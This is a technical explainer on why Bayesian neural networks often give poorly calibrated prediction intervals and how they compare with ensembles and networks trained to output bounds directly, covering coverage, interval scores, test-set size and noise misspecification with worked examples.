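# Why Bayesian neural networks often give weak prediction intervals, and how they compare with networks trained to output intervals directly

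## What a prediction interval is and the two ways a network can produce one

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. Engineers use them to forecast electricity demand and wind speed, to plan maintenance, and in other work where a bad surprise is expensive. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (Pearce, Zaki and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine predicted to fail in 60 days. That number alone is a poor basis for scheduling a repair, but an interval of 45 to 65 days, at 99% probability, makes the decision easy.

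The stated probability is the interval's nominal level, written 1 − α, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Coverage is the share of new observations that fall inside their intervals. If a method's 95% intervals have only 70% coverage, 30% of observations fall outside them, six times the expected 5%.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which training tunes until the outputs match known examples. An ordinary network returns a single number for each input, with no interval. There are two main ways to get an interval. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, and the interval is calculated from that distribution. A direct interval method instead trains a network with two outputs, the lower and upper bounds of the interval.

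### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

Both routes start from the same picture of the data:

y = f(x) + ε

Here x is the input (the machine's sensor readings), f is an unknown function, and ε is noise with mean zero. Two machines with identical readings will fail on different days, perhaps because x leaves out some minor cause or because the process is random. The spread of y around f(x) is called noise, or aleatoric, uncertainty, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

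Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about f itself. Pearce and colleagues trace it to several causes. The network may be unable to reproduce f even with ideal weights, the training sample could easily have been different, and the data may not determine the weights well, especially where examples are sparse. They add that neural network researchers generally ignore the first cause because a large network can approximate almost any function.

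If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

σ²(total) = σ²(model) + σ²(noise)

The variances of independent errors add, so a model error with a standard deviation of 3 days and noise with a standard deviation of 4 days combine to a standard deviation of 5 days, not 7. The model error shrinks as training data near x become denser, leaving noise as the larger source of uncertainty. The noise may be constant or vary with x.

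The border between the two terms is less firm than the formula makes it look. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that it usually depends on the chosen model, and gives the example of a die roll, which is random only for someone who does not track the die's motion. Similarly, one more temperature sensor could let a network predict part of the machine's "noise".

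### Three intervals that look alike

Suppose a model predicts that the machine has 60 days of life left. The standard deviation is 3 days for model uncertainty and 4 days for noise, and both errors follow a normal distribution.

The 95% credible interval for f(x), the average life of all machines with these readings, is 60 ± 1.96 × 3, or about 54 to 66 days. The 95% prediction interval for this one machine is 60 ± 1.96 × 5, or about 50 to 70 days. It is wider because it also has to include the noise.

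A confidence interval also concerns f(x), and its endpoints may even be the same 54 and 66, but its probability has a different meaning. As Haußmann and colleagues explain, the true value is considered fixed and the data random, so over many repeated datasets, 95% of the confidence intervals built this way would contain the true value. With a credible interval, the probability applies to the unknown quantity, given the one dataset observed.

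A credible interval for f(x) is too narrow to serve as a prediction interval for y. Only about 76% of machines would fail within the credible interval of day 54 to day 66. More data makes the error worse. If a larger training set halves the model uncertainty to 1.5 days, the credible interval shrinks to about 57 to 63 days and contains only 51% of failures, while the correct prediction interval narrows much less. The two are easy to confuse because many papers use "credible interval" for ranges of y as well as ranges of f(x).

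### Averaging over plausible networks

The Bayesian route needs two ingredients. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over the weights θ before any data arrive; a common default gives every weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed data D if the weights were θ. The noise model sits inside the likelihood, for example as a normal distribution with some variance around the network's output. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

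p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Weight settings that fit the data well and that the prior did not rule out receive high posterior probability. The denominator in Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible weight setting, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of realistic size. Every practical BNN therefore relies on an approximation, either sampling from the posterior or replacing it with a simpler distribution (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*).

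What a user wants is a distribution for a new y at input x. This is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Each weight setting gives its own distribution for y, and the integral averages these distributions in proportion to the posterior probability of each setting. In practice, a finite average approximates the integral. For example, *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) runs several independent sampling chains, keeps multiple weight settings from each, and averages all their predictions.

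To produce the interval, we pick a network at random from the posterior samples, compute its output at x, add a random draw of noise, and repeat this thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the bounds of a 95% prediction interval. Without the noise draw, the same procedure gives the credible interval for the function.

The sum of variances from above reappears here as an identity of probability theory, the law of total variance:

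Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

The expectation and the outer variance are taken over the posterior. The first term is the noise variance averaged over plausible networks, and the second is how much those networks' predicted means vary. Both terms are computed within the model, so if the noise model is wrong, or the approximate posterior contains networks that are too similar, the interval will be wrong even though the identity holds.

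### Training two outputs to be the bounds

A direct method needs no prior, posterior or assumed shape for the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, penalises both wide intervals and too many observations outside them, so the two outputs should end up about as close together as the target coverage permits.

Training a network to output intervals directly has two drawbacks. A network trained to give 95% bounds can't supply an 80% interval, whereas a BNN's predictive distribution supplies an interval at any level. A single directly trained network also captures only the uncertainty from noise in the data. Pearce and colleagues criticized earlier direct methods for this second limitation, and their own method trains several networks and combines the bounds.

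### Mean-variance networks and deep ensembles

Two further designs serve as yardsticks in most comparisons, and neither belongs squarely to either route.

A mean-variance network has two outputs, but they are a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) instead of two bounds. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which for one observation is, up to a constant,

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

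The first term penalizes large predicted variance, and the second penalizes large errors, more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The 95% interval is μ(x) ± 1.96 σ(x). Because there is only one network, this interval again covers only noise uncertainty.

A deep ensemble estimates the missing part, uncertainty about the model, from how much several networks' predictions differ. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains five mean-variance networks on the same full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The ensemble's mean is the average of the five means. Its variance is the average of the five predicted variances plus the variance of the five means. Suppose the five networks predict 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63 days for the machine, each with a noise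 standard deviation of 4. The noise variance is 16 and the variance of the means is 4, so the total variance is 20, which gives an interval of about 51 to 69 days.

Both terms are needed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried the shortcut of training five ordinary networks and treating their disagreement as the whole uncertainty. On a large dataset for predicting a song's release year from audio features, the resulting 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test songs. Leaving out the disagreement can be just as harmful to coverage. In *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025), which predicts how sand deforms under load, the 95% intervals of single ensemble members had a median coverage of 51% on one simulated dataset. Pooling the members raised it to 96%.

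An ensemble uses the same arithmetic as a BNN, but its weight settings come from repeated training rather than from a posterior. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) argue that this difference is smaller than it looks. They prove that, if every member reaches the maximum of the likelihood, the ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the data. This prior is unusual because it puts all its probability on the trained networks themselves. The proof doesn't guarantee coverage. The case for using ensembles rests on their performance in practice, which the paper notes is usually better than that of BNNs.

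These ideas predate the current wave of deep learning. David MacKay worked out Bayesian inference for neural networks in his 1992 thesis, using a normal approximation to the posterior, and Radford Neal did so by sampling in his 1996 book. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed the mean-variance network in 1994. In 2011, Abbas Khosravi and colleagues published Lower Upper Bound Estimation (LUBE), which introduced the first loss built on coverage and width.

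### Why weak Bayesian intervals are a puzzle

In theory, a BNN's prediction intervals have the right coverage if the true weights are drawn from the prior and the data follow the likelihood. For any dataset, the 95% interval contains 95% of the posterior predictive probability by construction. Coverage averaged over all the datasets that could arise is therefore exactly 95%, however small the sample.

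This guarantee averages over the true functions that the prior allows, but a user faces only one. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish this prior-averaged coverage from coverage for a single fixed true function, which Bayesian intervals do not guarantee in general. The prior-averaged guarantee also needs the right prior, the right noise model and the exact posterior, and a practical BNN is unlikely to have any of them. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) blame a misspecified model and approximate inference for 90% intervals that do not contain the outcome 90% of the time. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) adds scarce data as a cause and describes the problem as especially acute in neural networks.

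Coverage can fall far short of the nominal level. *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)* (Shahbaba and Moslemi, 2026) measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on artificial data with 5,000 observations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that is exact given unlimited running time, reached 72%. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, reached 77%. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at prediction time and uses the variation in its predictions to estimate uncertainty, reached 62%, and an ensemble reached 45%. On the song-year data, coverage for the established methods ranged from 81% to 86%, and HMC had the highest.

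The result is more striking because the data were artificial. A network with normal noise generated them, so misspecification should have been mild, though not absent, since the true weights came from a uniform distribution and the prior was normal. But the HMC figure is weak evidence against the exact posterior. For the slowest-moving weight, 2,000 samples carried about as much information as 43 independent ones, so the sampler may not have explored enough. The experiment shows that the intervals fell short, but it does not show whether the model or the computation was the cause.

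Small samples make the intervals worse, at least for dropout. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026), dropout's 95% intervals covered 45% of held-out materials when the networks trained on 10 or 20 measured examples, and 78% when they trained on 50 or more.

Some Bayesian neural networks do produce intervals with close to nominal coverage, and an explanation of weak Bayesian intervals has to account for them too. *Bayesian Neural Factor Copula Model for Spatial Data* (2026) reports that the 95% intervals from its most flexible model, whose weights are sampled by a stochastic-gradient method, had coverage close to 95% in every scenario. *Variational Bayesian Bow tie Neural Networks with Shrinkage* (2024) compares several variational Bayesian networks on standard regression datasets and finds that some are overconfident, while its own has coverage close to 95%.

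A prediction interval can be weak in several ways, but the most common complaint is that it is too narrow. *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors* (2018) explains that an overconfident network concentrates its predictive probability in a small range, so an interval taken from that distribution will be too narrow.

Intervals can also be too wide. The pooled 95% intervals from the Bayesian network in *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* had 99% coverage on the same simulated data. Intervals that are too wide are a safer error than intervals that are too narrow, but they are less informative. Wide intervals can also have too little coverage. In one scenario of *Bayesian Neural Factor Copula Model for Spatial Data*, a more restrictive version of the model gave much wider intervals than the flexible one and still covered less than 95%.

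Prediction intervals can have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage in particular regions, and this is the easiest fault to miss. For example, coverage of 100% on three quarters of the inputs and 80% on the rest averages to exactly 95%. In a simple regression by Haußmann and colleagues, a BNN and three other methods all came close to nominal coverage within the range of the training data. When the test set also included points beyond that range, coverage for all four clearly differed from the nominal level. The data no longer constrained the intervals at those points, so they depended mainly on each method's built-in assumptions.

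## Scoring an interval: coverage, width and what a test set can show

Scoring prediction intervals takes a test set: observations that played no part in training. For each one, the method supplies a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and the observed value y falls either between them or outside. The measured coverage goes by the name of prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). For n test observations it is

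PICP = (number of observations with L ≤ y ≤ U) / n

The mean prediction interval width (MPIW) is the average of U − L over the same observations. It has the units of y, so it can't be compared across datasets. Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro (2020), in *Prediction Intervals*, give the usual remedy of dividing MPIW by the range of y (largest value minus smallest). They also warn that a network with two free outputs sometimes puts the lower bound above the upper one. These crossed intervals have negative width, so they lower the average and make the method look better than it is.

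Neither coverage nor width is enough alone. An interval from day 0 to day 10,000 contains the failure date of almost any machine, and an interval of zero width has the best possible MPIW. Papers therefore report both, but two numbers do not give a single ranking. If one method has 94% coverage and a width of 18 days, and another has 96% and 21 days, the choice depends on how much extra width is acceptable in exchange for missing fewer failures. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) counts intervals as valid when coverage is at or above the nominal level. Other papers combine the two numbers into a coverage-width criterion, which is still the main measure in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025).

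Coverage also cannot exceed 100%, so intervals three times too wide and intervals ten times too wide both have a PICP of about 100%. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, suggests also reporting the ratio of the intervals' mean width to the width of the range that holds the central 95% of the observed errors. A ratio of 3 means that the intervals are, on average, three times as wide as that range.

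### The interval score

The interval score puts a price on each miss:

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y misses the interval)

A lower score is better, and the second term is zero when y is inside the interval. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so missing by one unit adds as much to the score as 40 units of width. If the interval for the machine is 50 to 70 days and it fails on day 61, the score is 20. If it fails on day 72, the score is 20 + 40 × 2 = 100.

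For a 95% interval, the factor 2/α makes the expected score lowest when the bounds are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of y. Suppose the upper bound moves up by a small amount. The width term always rises by that amount, while the penalty falls by 2/α times that amount whenever y lies above the bound. The two effects balance on average when the probability that y lies above the bound is α/2, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound.

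The machine's total standard deviation is 5 days, so the correct prediction interval is 19.6 days wide and has an expected score of 23.4. The credible interval for f(x) is only 11.8 days wide, but its misses raise its expected score to 35.3. An interval twice as wide as the correct one almost never misses, but its expected score is 39.2, nearly all of which comes from its width.

A score is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if only the honest report achieves the best expected score. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove that the interval score is essentially the only strictly proper choice for intervals with equal probability in each tail, if the score must treat high and low misses alike and not depend on where zero lies on the scale. They also prove that, in practically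 relevant settings, no strictly proper score exists for the shortest interval with the nominal coverage, which many papers describe as the ideal. For a skewed distribution, the shortest interval differs from the equal-tailed one, so a method that finds the shortest interval will do slightly worse on the interval score.

Ranking intervals by coverage and width can give the wrong order even when coverage is perfect. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated 100,000 steps of a series whose volatility changes from step to step and compared three kinds of 95% interval for the next value.

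| Interval | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles of the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| One fixed interval for all steps | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest mean width with 95% coverage overall | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last interval scores best on coverage and width, but it shrinks to a single point when volatility is highest and so misses the hardest cases. Covering those steps would take very wide intervals, while covering slightly more of the quiet steps reaches 95% with less added width. Any training loss that contains only average width and average coverage is minimized by intervals with the same flaw.

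### Scores for a whole distribution

A BNN supplies a full predictive distribution, which opens up two more scores. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the predicted density at the observed value, averaged over the test set. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares F, the predicted cumulative distribution, with a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

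The indicator 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. CRPS has the units of y and reduces to the absolute error when the prediction is a single number. Both scores are strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) describes CRPS as combining the errors of the predicted percentiles at every level, whereas the interval score uses only the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2.

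The log-likelihood depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the observed value, and ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to that value. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and the second has mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The first has the better log-likelihood (−9.37 against −9.69) because its longer tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on a weighted sum of interval scores at 11 levels, which approximates CRPS (87.8 against 103.9, lower being better), because more of its probability is close to 190.

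Different proper scores can therefore be optimized by different widths when a distribution's shape is wrong. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure from a five-member weather ensemble and multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by a factor r. The log-likelihood was best at r = 2.41 and CRPS at r = 1.62. They also tried the predicted density without the logarithm, which is an improper score. It was best at r = 0.05, which makes the forecasts nearly certain, even though the ensemble's typical error was 1.55 times its spread before scaling.

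A good log-likelihood does not guarantee good intervals, since it also rewards accurate means. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, constructed an example that compares 68% intervals from two models. One model estimated the mean well but understated the spread. The other overestimated the mean and widened its spread to match. The first had a marginally better log-likelihood (−3.109 against −3.110) but much worse coverage (57% against 67%). However, the intervals in this example are judged only by coverage. The second model's intervals were also off-centre, which the interval score would penalise.

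The same ambiguity affects a well-known result, in which Monte Carlo dropout matched or beat two earlier Bayesian approximations in log-likelihood on ten standard datasets. It also had the smallest prediction errors on nine of them, and Sluijterman and colleagues point out that the gain in log-likelihood may therefore come entirely from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

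Coverage at 95% is also weak evidence about other levels. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) examined 33 sets of predicted material properties. Of the 23 sets whose errors were regular enough to test, 18 passed at 95%. At 67%, coverage was too high in all 33. Heavy-tailed errors produce this pattern because the interval within ±1.96 standard deviations holds close to 95% of the probability for many bell-shaped distributions, but the share within ±1 standard deviation varies much more.

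A network trained to output intervals directly doesn't produce a density or cumulative distribution, so neither log-likelihood nor CRPS applies to it. Comparisons with Bayesian neural networks have to use coverage, width and the interval score.

### Right on average, wrong at particular inputs

PICP averages over all inputs, so it estimates marginal coverage rather than pointwise coverage, which is the probability that the interval contains y at a particular x.

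The two come apart when a model assumes constant noise but the real noise varies. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the inputs and 1.5 on the other half, and the model knows f(x) exactly. A model with one noise level will estimate the pooled value:

√((0.5² + 1.5²) / 2) = 1.118

Its 95% interval is f(x) ± 1.96 × 1.118, or f(x) ± 2.19. On the quiet half, 2.19 is more than four standard deviations, so coverage is almost 100%. On the noisy half, it is only 1.46 standard deviations, so coverage is 86%. The average is 93%, close to the 95% target. Widening the interval slightly, to ±2.47, would bring the average to 95%, but coverage on the noisy half would still be only 90%.

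The constant interval does get a worse interval score. It is 4.38 wide and scores 6.30, while intervals matched to each half have an average width of 3.92 and an expected score of 4.68. But a score of 6.30 is hard to judge without a better method to compare it with, and the data are not labelled "quiet" and "noisy".

One check is to group the test points, for example by predicted value, and compute coverage in each group. Pernot (2022) did this for an artificial dataset with varying noise and a constant uncertainty estimate, and found 93% coverage overall, but intervals that were too narrow by a factor of about 2 in some groups and too wide by a factor of about 2.3 in others.

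Checking coverage by group reveals a fault only if the groups line up with it. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, instead train a classifier to predict from x whether y will fall inside its interval. If coverage is 95% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting 95%. If a classifier does better on points not used to train it, coverage is off for some inputs, and the size of the improvement gives a lower bound on the average gap between actual coverage and 95%. In the two-noise example, a good classifier would learn to predict 100% on one half of the inputs and 86% on the other, and the true average gap is about 7 percentage points.

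Finding nothing with a classifier is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might have found something. Braun and colleagues also note that no method can guarantee exact pointwise coverage without strong assumptions about the data. Pointwise coverage can still be tested and improved on real data, even though it won't be perfect.

### How far chance moves measured coverage

A test set is a sample, so PICP would vary even if the true coverage were exactly 95%. Each test point is either inside or outside, which makes the count binomial. The standard error of PICP is

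√(0.95 × 0.05 / n)

This matters because the usual benchmarks are small. Most published comparisons use some of the ten datasets that José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams assembled in 2015, with 10% of each held out for testing. That leaves 51 test points from the 506 rows of Boston housing data, for a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 31 from the 308 rows of yacht data, for a standard error of 4 points. The song-year data are much larger, with 515,345 songs, so a 10% test set gives a standard error of 0.1 points.

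A test set of 51 points cannot give a coverage of exactly 95%, because 48 hits make 94.1% and 49 make 96.1%. Intervals with a true coverage of 95% would contain all 51 points about 7% of the time, and all 31 yacht points about 20% of the time. The textbook range of ±1.96 standard errors is unreliable when coverage is this close to 100%. Pernot recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. For 46 hits out of 51, a measured coverage of 90%, the Wilson interval runs from 78% to 96%, so the result is compatible with a true coverage of 95%.

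Pernot also calculated how many points a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting that coverage misses its target. Telling 90% coverage from a 95% target takes about 200 points, and detecting a gap of one percentage point takes more than 2,000. Checking coverage group by group takes more points in total, because each group needs enough of its own. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) aims for about 150 points per group, the number needed to tell 99% coverage from 95%.

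Researchers usually repeat the random split, often 20 times, and average the results. For the Boston data this produces 1,020 test predictions, but from at most 506 different data points. The results are therefore not independent, so the standard error does not shrink by the full factor of √20.

### One test set or many simulated ones

Even with an unlimited test set, PICP would still vary by chance because the intervals depend on the training sample. A single evaluation can therefore make a correct method look badly wrong. Sluijterman and colleagues showed this in a case where the correct interval is known. They fitted a straight line to 25 points, built an 80% prediction interval from classical theory, and measured PICP on 500 test points. Over 500 repetitions with new data, PICP ranged from 58% to 92%. The binomial standard error with 500 test points is under 2 percentage points, so most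 of this spread came from variation in the 25 training points.

The conclusion that nobody can test the quality of a prediction interval on a single dataset is right for claims about a method, such as "this kind of BNN gives 95% coverage", but too strong for claims about one trained network. In *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, Staber and Da Veiga (2022) define prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) as coverage given the training set at hand. An engineer about to deploy one particular network wants to know this coverage, and a large test set from the same source measures it well, though it does not show coverage at particular inputs.

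PICP depends on total uncertainty, so an overestimate of the noise can hide an underestimate of model uncertainty. In one simulation with few data in the middle of the input range, Monte Carlo dropout had 83% coverage against a target of 80%, while an ensemble trained on resampled data had 75%. Dropout also had the better log-likelihood. Yet its intervals for f(x) were narrowest where the data were sparse, which is where model uncertainty should be largest.

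Their alternative is to simulate:

1. Choose a true function f(x) and a noise distribution, and generate one fixed set of test inputs.
2. Generate a training set, train the network and construct its intervals. Repeat this about 100 times with new training sets.
3. At each test input, average the probability that a new y falls inside the interval over all the repetitions. With normal noise, this probability follows exactly from the bounds.
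4. Average the squared difference between these coverages and the nominal level over the test inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues call this a Brier score.

PICP averages over inputs, so coverage that is too high at some inputs can offset coverage that is too low at others. The Brier score used here averages over training sets first, separately for each input, so these errors remain visible. In a simulation with noise that varied with x, the resampling ensemble assumed constant noise and dropout did not. The ensemble's average PICP was slightly closer to the 90% target, but its Brier score was ten times worse, at 0.011 against 0.0011. These scores correspond to typical errors in pointwise coverage of about 10 percentage points for the ensemble and 3 for dropout.

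To get closer to real problems, they fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the Boston data and treated its predictions as the true function. They fitted a second forest to the squared errors to get the noise variance. In most simulations, the ensemble and dropout both had a PICP fairly close to the 80% target. But at almost every individual input, the intervals were too wide or too narrow, with a typical coverage error of 16 percentage points for the ensemble and 18 for dropout.

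Simulation can also show how wide an interval needs to be. Ries, Adams and colleagues, in *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models*, included an "oracle" model that was given the form of the true function and only had to estimate its coefficients. Across 100 simulated datasets, its 90% intervals had the right coverage. The network ensembles' intervals were narrower than the oracle's, and their coverage was far too low. On real data, without an oracle for comparison, those narrow intervals could have been mistaken for precise ones.

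Testing on repeated simulations takes a lot of computing time, since every method must train 100 times or more, and the results depend on the function and noise chosen for the simulation. The Boston simulation's designers chose normal noise, so it can't show how a method that assumes normal noise performs when that assumption is wrong. For very large datasets, Sluijterman and colleagues suggest splitting the real data into one test set and 100 separate training sets. This tests prediction intervals without simulated data, but it can't test intervals for f(x), because f(x) remains unknown.

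## Choosing the noise model and prior, and reading an interval off the posterior

Even an exact posterior can give poor prediction intervals. Bayes' rule only combines a prior with a likelihood, so if either is wrong, the intervals can be wrong too.

### The guarantee and what it averages over

A BNN's 95% intervals have exactly 95% coverage on average if the true weights come from the prior and the data follow the likelihood.

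The proof is short. Given the training set D, the distribution of a new observation y is then exactly the posterior predictive distribution, and each interval C(D) holds 95% of it:

P(y ∈ C(D)) = ∫ P(y ∈ C(D) | D) p(D) dD = 0.95

Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, prove the equivalent result for intervals around a physical parameter. They consider it more academic than practical, and warn that in some problems a 95% credible interval has zero coverage at certain parameter values. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, contrast the Bayesian probability with the stricter requirement of at least 95% coverage for every distribution that could have produced the data.

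A model with one unknown number, μ, shows that a prediction interval can have 95% coverage on average over the prior but much lower coverage for some values of μ. The prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is one training observation, equal to μ plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the task is to predict a second. The 95% prediction interval is half the first observation plus or minus 2.40. Its coverage is 97% if μ is 0, 89% if μ is 2 and 79% if μ is 3. Values as large as 3 are rare under the prior, so the average over the prior is still 95%.

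Now suppose the prior is wrong, and the true values of μ have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Average coverage drops to 80%. The proof no longer applies, because it requires the prior used in the analysis to match the distribution that generated the parameters (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025, *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*). With ten training observations instead of one, coverage recovers to 94%, because the data outweigh the prior. In a neural network, this happens only at inputs where there is enough training data.

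### Leaving out the noise

The most avoidable error is leaving the observation noise out of the interval. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) describes the usual way to get a credible interval for a parameter, which is to sort the posterior samples and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. This is correct for a parameter such as a treatment effect, but applied to a network's sampled outputs at x, it gives a credible interval for f(x), not a prediction interval for y.

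Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the sampled outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the outputs give an interval of ±0.59 around the predicted mean. The difference between a new observation and that mean has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04, so the interval covers only 43% of observations instead of 95%. The correct 95% interval is ±2.05.

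With normal errors, coverage depends only on r, the model standard deviation divided by the noise standard deviation:

coverage = 2Φ(1.96 r / √(1 + r²)) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Coverage is 94% when r is 3, 83% when r is 1 and 15% when r is 0.1. The mistake therefore barely reduces coverage on nearly noise-free data, such as the output of a computer simulation, but reduces it severely on noisy measurements with a large training set.

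*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) compared methods on nine real regression datasets, and its intervals for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were built without a step that adds observation noise. For the ensemble, it trained 40 ordinary networks and used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their outputs as a 95% prediction interval. For dropout, it made 200 predictions per input and discarded the top and bottom 2.5%. Low coverage from such intervals is weak evidence about whether either method estimates model uncertainty well, because without that noise even a perfect estimate would give intervals that are too narrow.

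*Exploring Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Construction of Prediction Intervals* (2021) criticises dropout methods for measuring only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of the recipe above, but estimating the noise and adding it to each dropout prediction is a simple fix.

### The wrong noise distribution

Adding noise helps only if its distribution is roughly right. A common choice is normal noise with the same standard deviation at every input. If the real noise varies with x, intervals will be too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others, as in the earlier example with one quiet and one noisy half.

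Skewed noise causes a different problem. Suppose the noise follows an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, shifted so that its mean is zero. The noise never falls below −1 but has a long upper tail. A model that knows f(x) and the standard deviation exactly, but assumes normal noise, gives a 95% interval of f(x) ± 1.96.

The normal 95% interval covers 94.8% of observations, but all the misses are above it, and its lower bound is almost a full standard deviation below the smallest possible value. The correct equal-tailed interval runs from f(x) − 0.97 to f(x) + 2.69 and has an expected interval score of 4.7, against 6.0 for the normal interval. The close match in coverage at 95% is a coincidence. The same model's 80% interval covers 90% of observations, and its 99% interval covers only 97%, missing almost three times as often as it should.

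McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, found a similar problem in astronomical data. They predicted redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched an object's light) for about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colour. Most redshifts were low, with a long tail of high ones. The Bayesian intervals were systematically overconfident at nominal levels above 90%.

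The model was a polynomial regression with 21 coefficients, not a neural network, which makes the cause easier to identify. So many observations left little uncertainty about so few coefficients, so better sampling from the posterior could hardly have helped. The cause was that the model's tails were too thin for the data.

### Letting the network learn the shape

The network can instead learn the shape of the distribution. One way is to divide the range of y into bins and train the network to give each bin a probability. The resulting histogram can be skewed, have several peaks and change with x.

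In 2018, *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors* tested intervals from such histograms. Its networks were classifiers over 10, 30 or 60 bins, each with a single set of trained weights, so they were not Bayesian. The audio networks had two long short-term memory layers, which process a recording step by step. The image networks were convolutional, with eight residual blocks, whose shortcuts carry a block's input past its layers. The paper uses "posterior" for the histogram a network outputs, not for a distribution over weights.

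The four tasks were to predict a speaker's age and the ratio of speech to background noise from a recording, and a person's age and the camera's ISO setting from a photograph. For each task and number of bins, the paper compared test coverage with nominal levels of 66%, 80% and 90%. The gap ranged from 0.29 to 22.11 percentage points and exceeded 10 points in 16 of the 36 comparisons.

The paper reports only the size of these gaps, so most could mean either too much or too little coverage. At the 90% level, coverage can't be more than 10 points too high, so the three gaps larger than that must mean too little coverage. They were 11.8 and 11.0 points for two of the speaker-age networks and 14.3 points for one of the photo-age networks, which puts actual coverage at about 78%, 79% and 76%.

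Some of the other gaps may come from the bins. The method built each interval by adding whole bins until they held at least the nominal probability, which tends to make intervals too wide when there are only ten bins.

These older results come from non-Bayesian networks, so they don't measure how well a BNN works. They do show that a flexible noise distribution can still be badly calibrated when a network learns it from data. Putting a distribution over the weights would add model uncertainty but would not by itself correct a badly learned histogram.

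### Why more data may not help

A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces the true distribution of the data. Bayesian model uncertainty does not measure misspecification, and it usually shrinks as data accumulate even though the model remains misspecified.

The reason lies in what the posterior optimises. Among all distributions Q over the weights, the Bayesian posterior is the one that minimises

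E_Q[ −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from the prior. As n grows, the KL term shrinks relative to the first term. The first term averages the losses of weight settings that are each used on their own, so it is smallest when Q puts all its probability on the setting with the lowest loss. In most regular models, the posterior therefore concentrates on that setting, even if its loss is still high.

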